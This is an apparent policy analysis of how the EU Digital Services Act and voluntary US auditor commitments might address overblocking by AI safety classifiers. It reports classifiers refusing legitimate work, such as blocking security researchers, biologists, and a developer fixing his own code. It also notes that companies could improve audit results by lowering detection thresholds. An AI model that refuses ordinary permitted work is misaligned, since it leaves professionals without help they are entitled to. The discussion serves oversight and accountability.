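It is unclear whether all this applies to the chatbot. A request for the names of local election candidates should fall under the Act, but a conversation about whom to vote for may not, according to Stan (2026) in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform*. In *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) think the chat function could still be covered, because OpenAI has to assess risks from its search service and "related systems", and chat arguably qualifies as one. The Commission can also investigate related systems where applicable, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *ChatGPT faces extra obligations under DSA*.

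Even on the broad reading, an annual audit would check whether OpenAI had met its legal duties, so it would examine overblocking only if someone treated it as one of the risks. One could reasonably argue that it is a risk for journalists, since refusing to summarise a public inquiry affects access to information. That argument is harder to make for a penetration tester who wants an exploit, and the Commission's notice doesn't mention Codex or OpenAI's developer interface, where much of that work happens. Claude, whose classifiers caused most of the complaints from security researchers and biologists, was not among the three services designated that day.

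Researcher access may be more promising. Vermeulen and Lemoine explain that vetted researchers will be able to request data from OpenAI to study systemic risks and judge whether its measures against them are adequate. A researcher could ask for a random sample of blocked requests, or for block rates by language and country. OpenAI would probably object on privacy grounds, and it may not know its users' professions. Other researchers have a right only to publicly accessible data on ChatGPT's interface, which is of little use here because most conversations are private.

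### The auditors that US companies have agreed to hire

In the United States, the commitments are voluntary. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed with the White House to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026. There is no deadline for the auditors to finish. Each company is also to form an internal team to monitor model safety and announce a timetable for technical safety controls by 31 December. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027. The companies also aim to have an independent board committee meet by then to review compliance.

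None of these commitments mentions legitimate users blocked by the controls. An auditor with the narrowest remit would check only whether the safeguards catch misuse. A company could then improve its audit result by lowering the detector's threshold, even though this would block more professionals.

An audit could have a broader remit and check whether the detector works as the company intends. The Hitavada's *Tech giants vow to safeguard 'super intelligence'* (2026) quotes Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, as saying that the accord should give people confidence that the technology works "in the way that we intend". A classifier that stops a developer from fixing his own code presumably fails that test. But Anthropic intends to keep professional virologists off Fable 5, so an auditor who applied the same test would find nothing wrong with those blocks.

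The accord also doesn't establish who may do the auditing. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, complains that it doesn't specify auditors' qualifications, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai runs a firm that sells this kind of audit and would benefit from stricter standards, but is right to worry that customers may read a favourable report on a narrow question as approval of the whole system. Desai wants reports to state what the auditor examined and left out.

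The companies should settle this in the contracts, which they have until the end of December to sign. To cover overblocking, the contracts would have to give the auditor a random sample of blocked requests, access to experts from the affected professions and permission to run impostor tests. They would also have to require testing more than once a year. Desai mentions a new certification for AI agents that includes quarterly retesting, but Anthropic changed Fable 5's safeguards in July, August and September 2026, so even a quarterly test could have missed two of the three versions.
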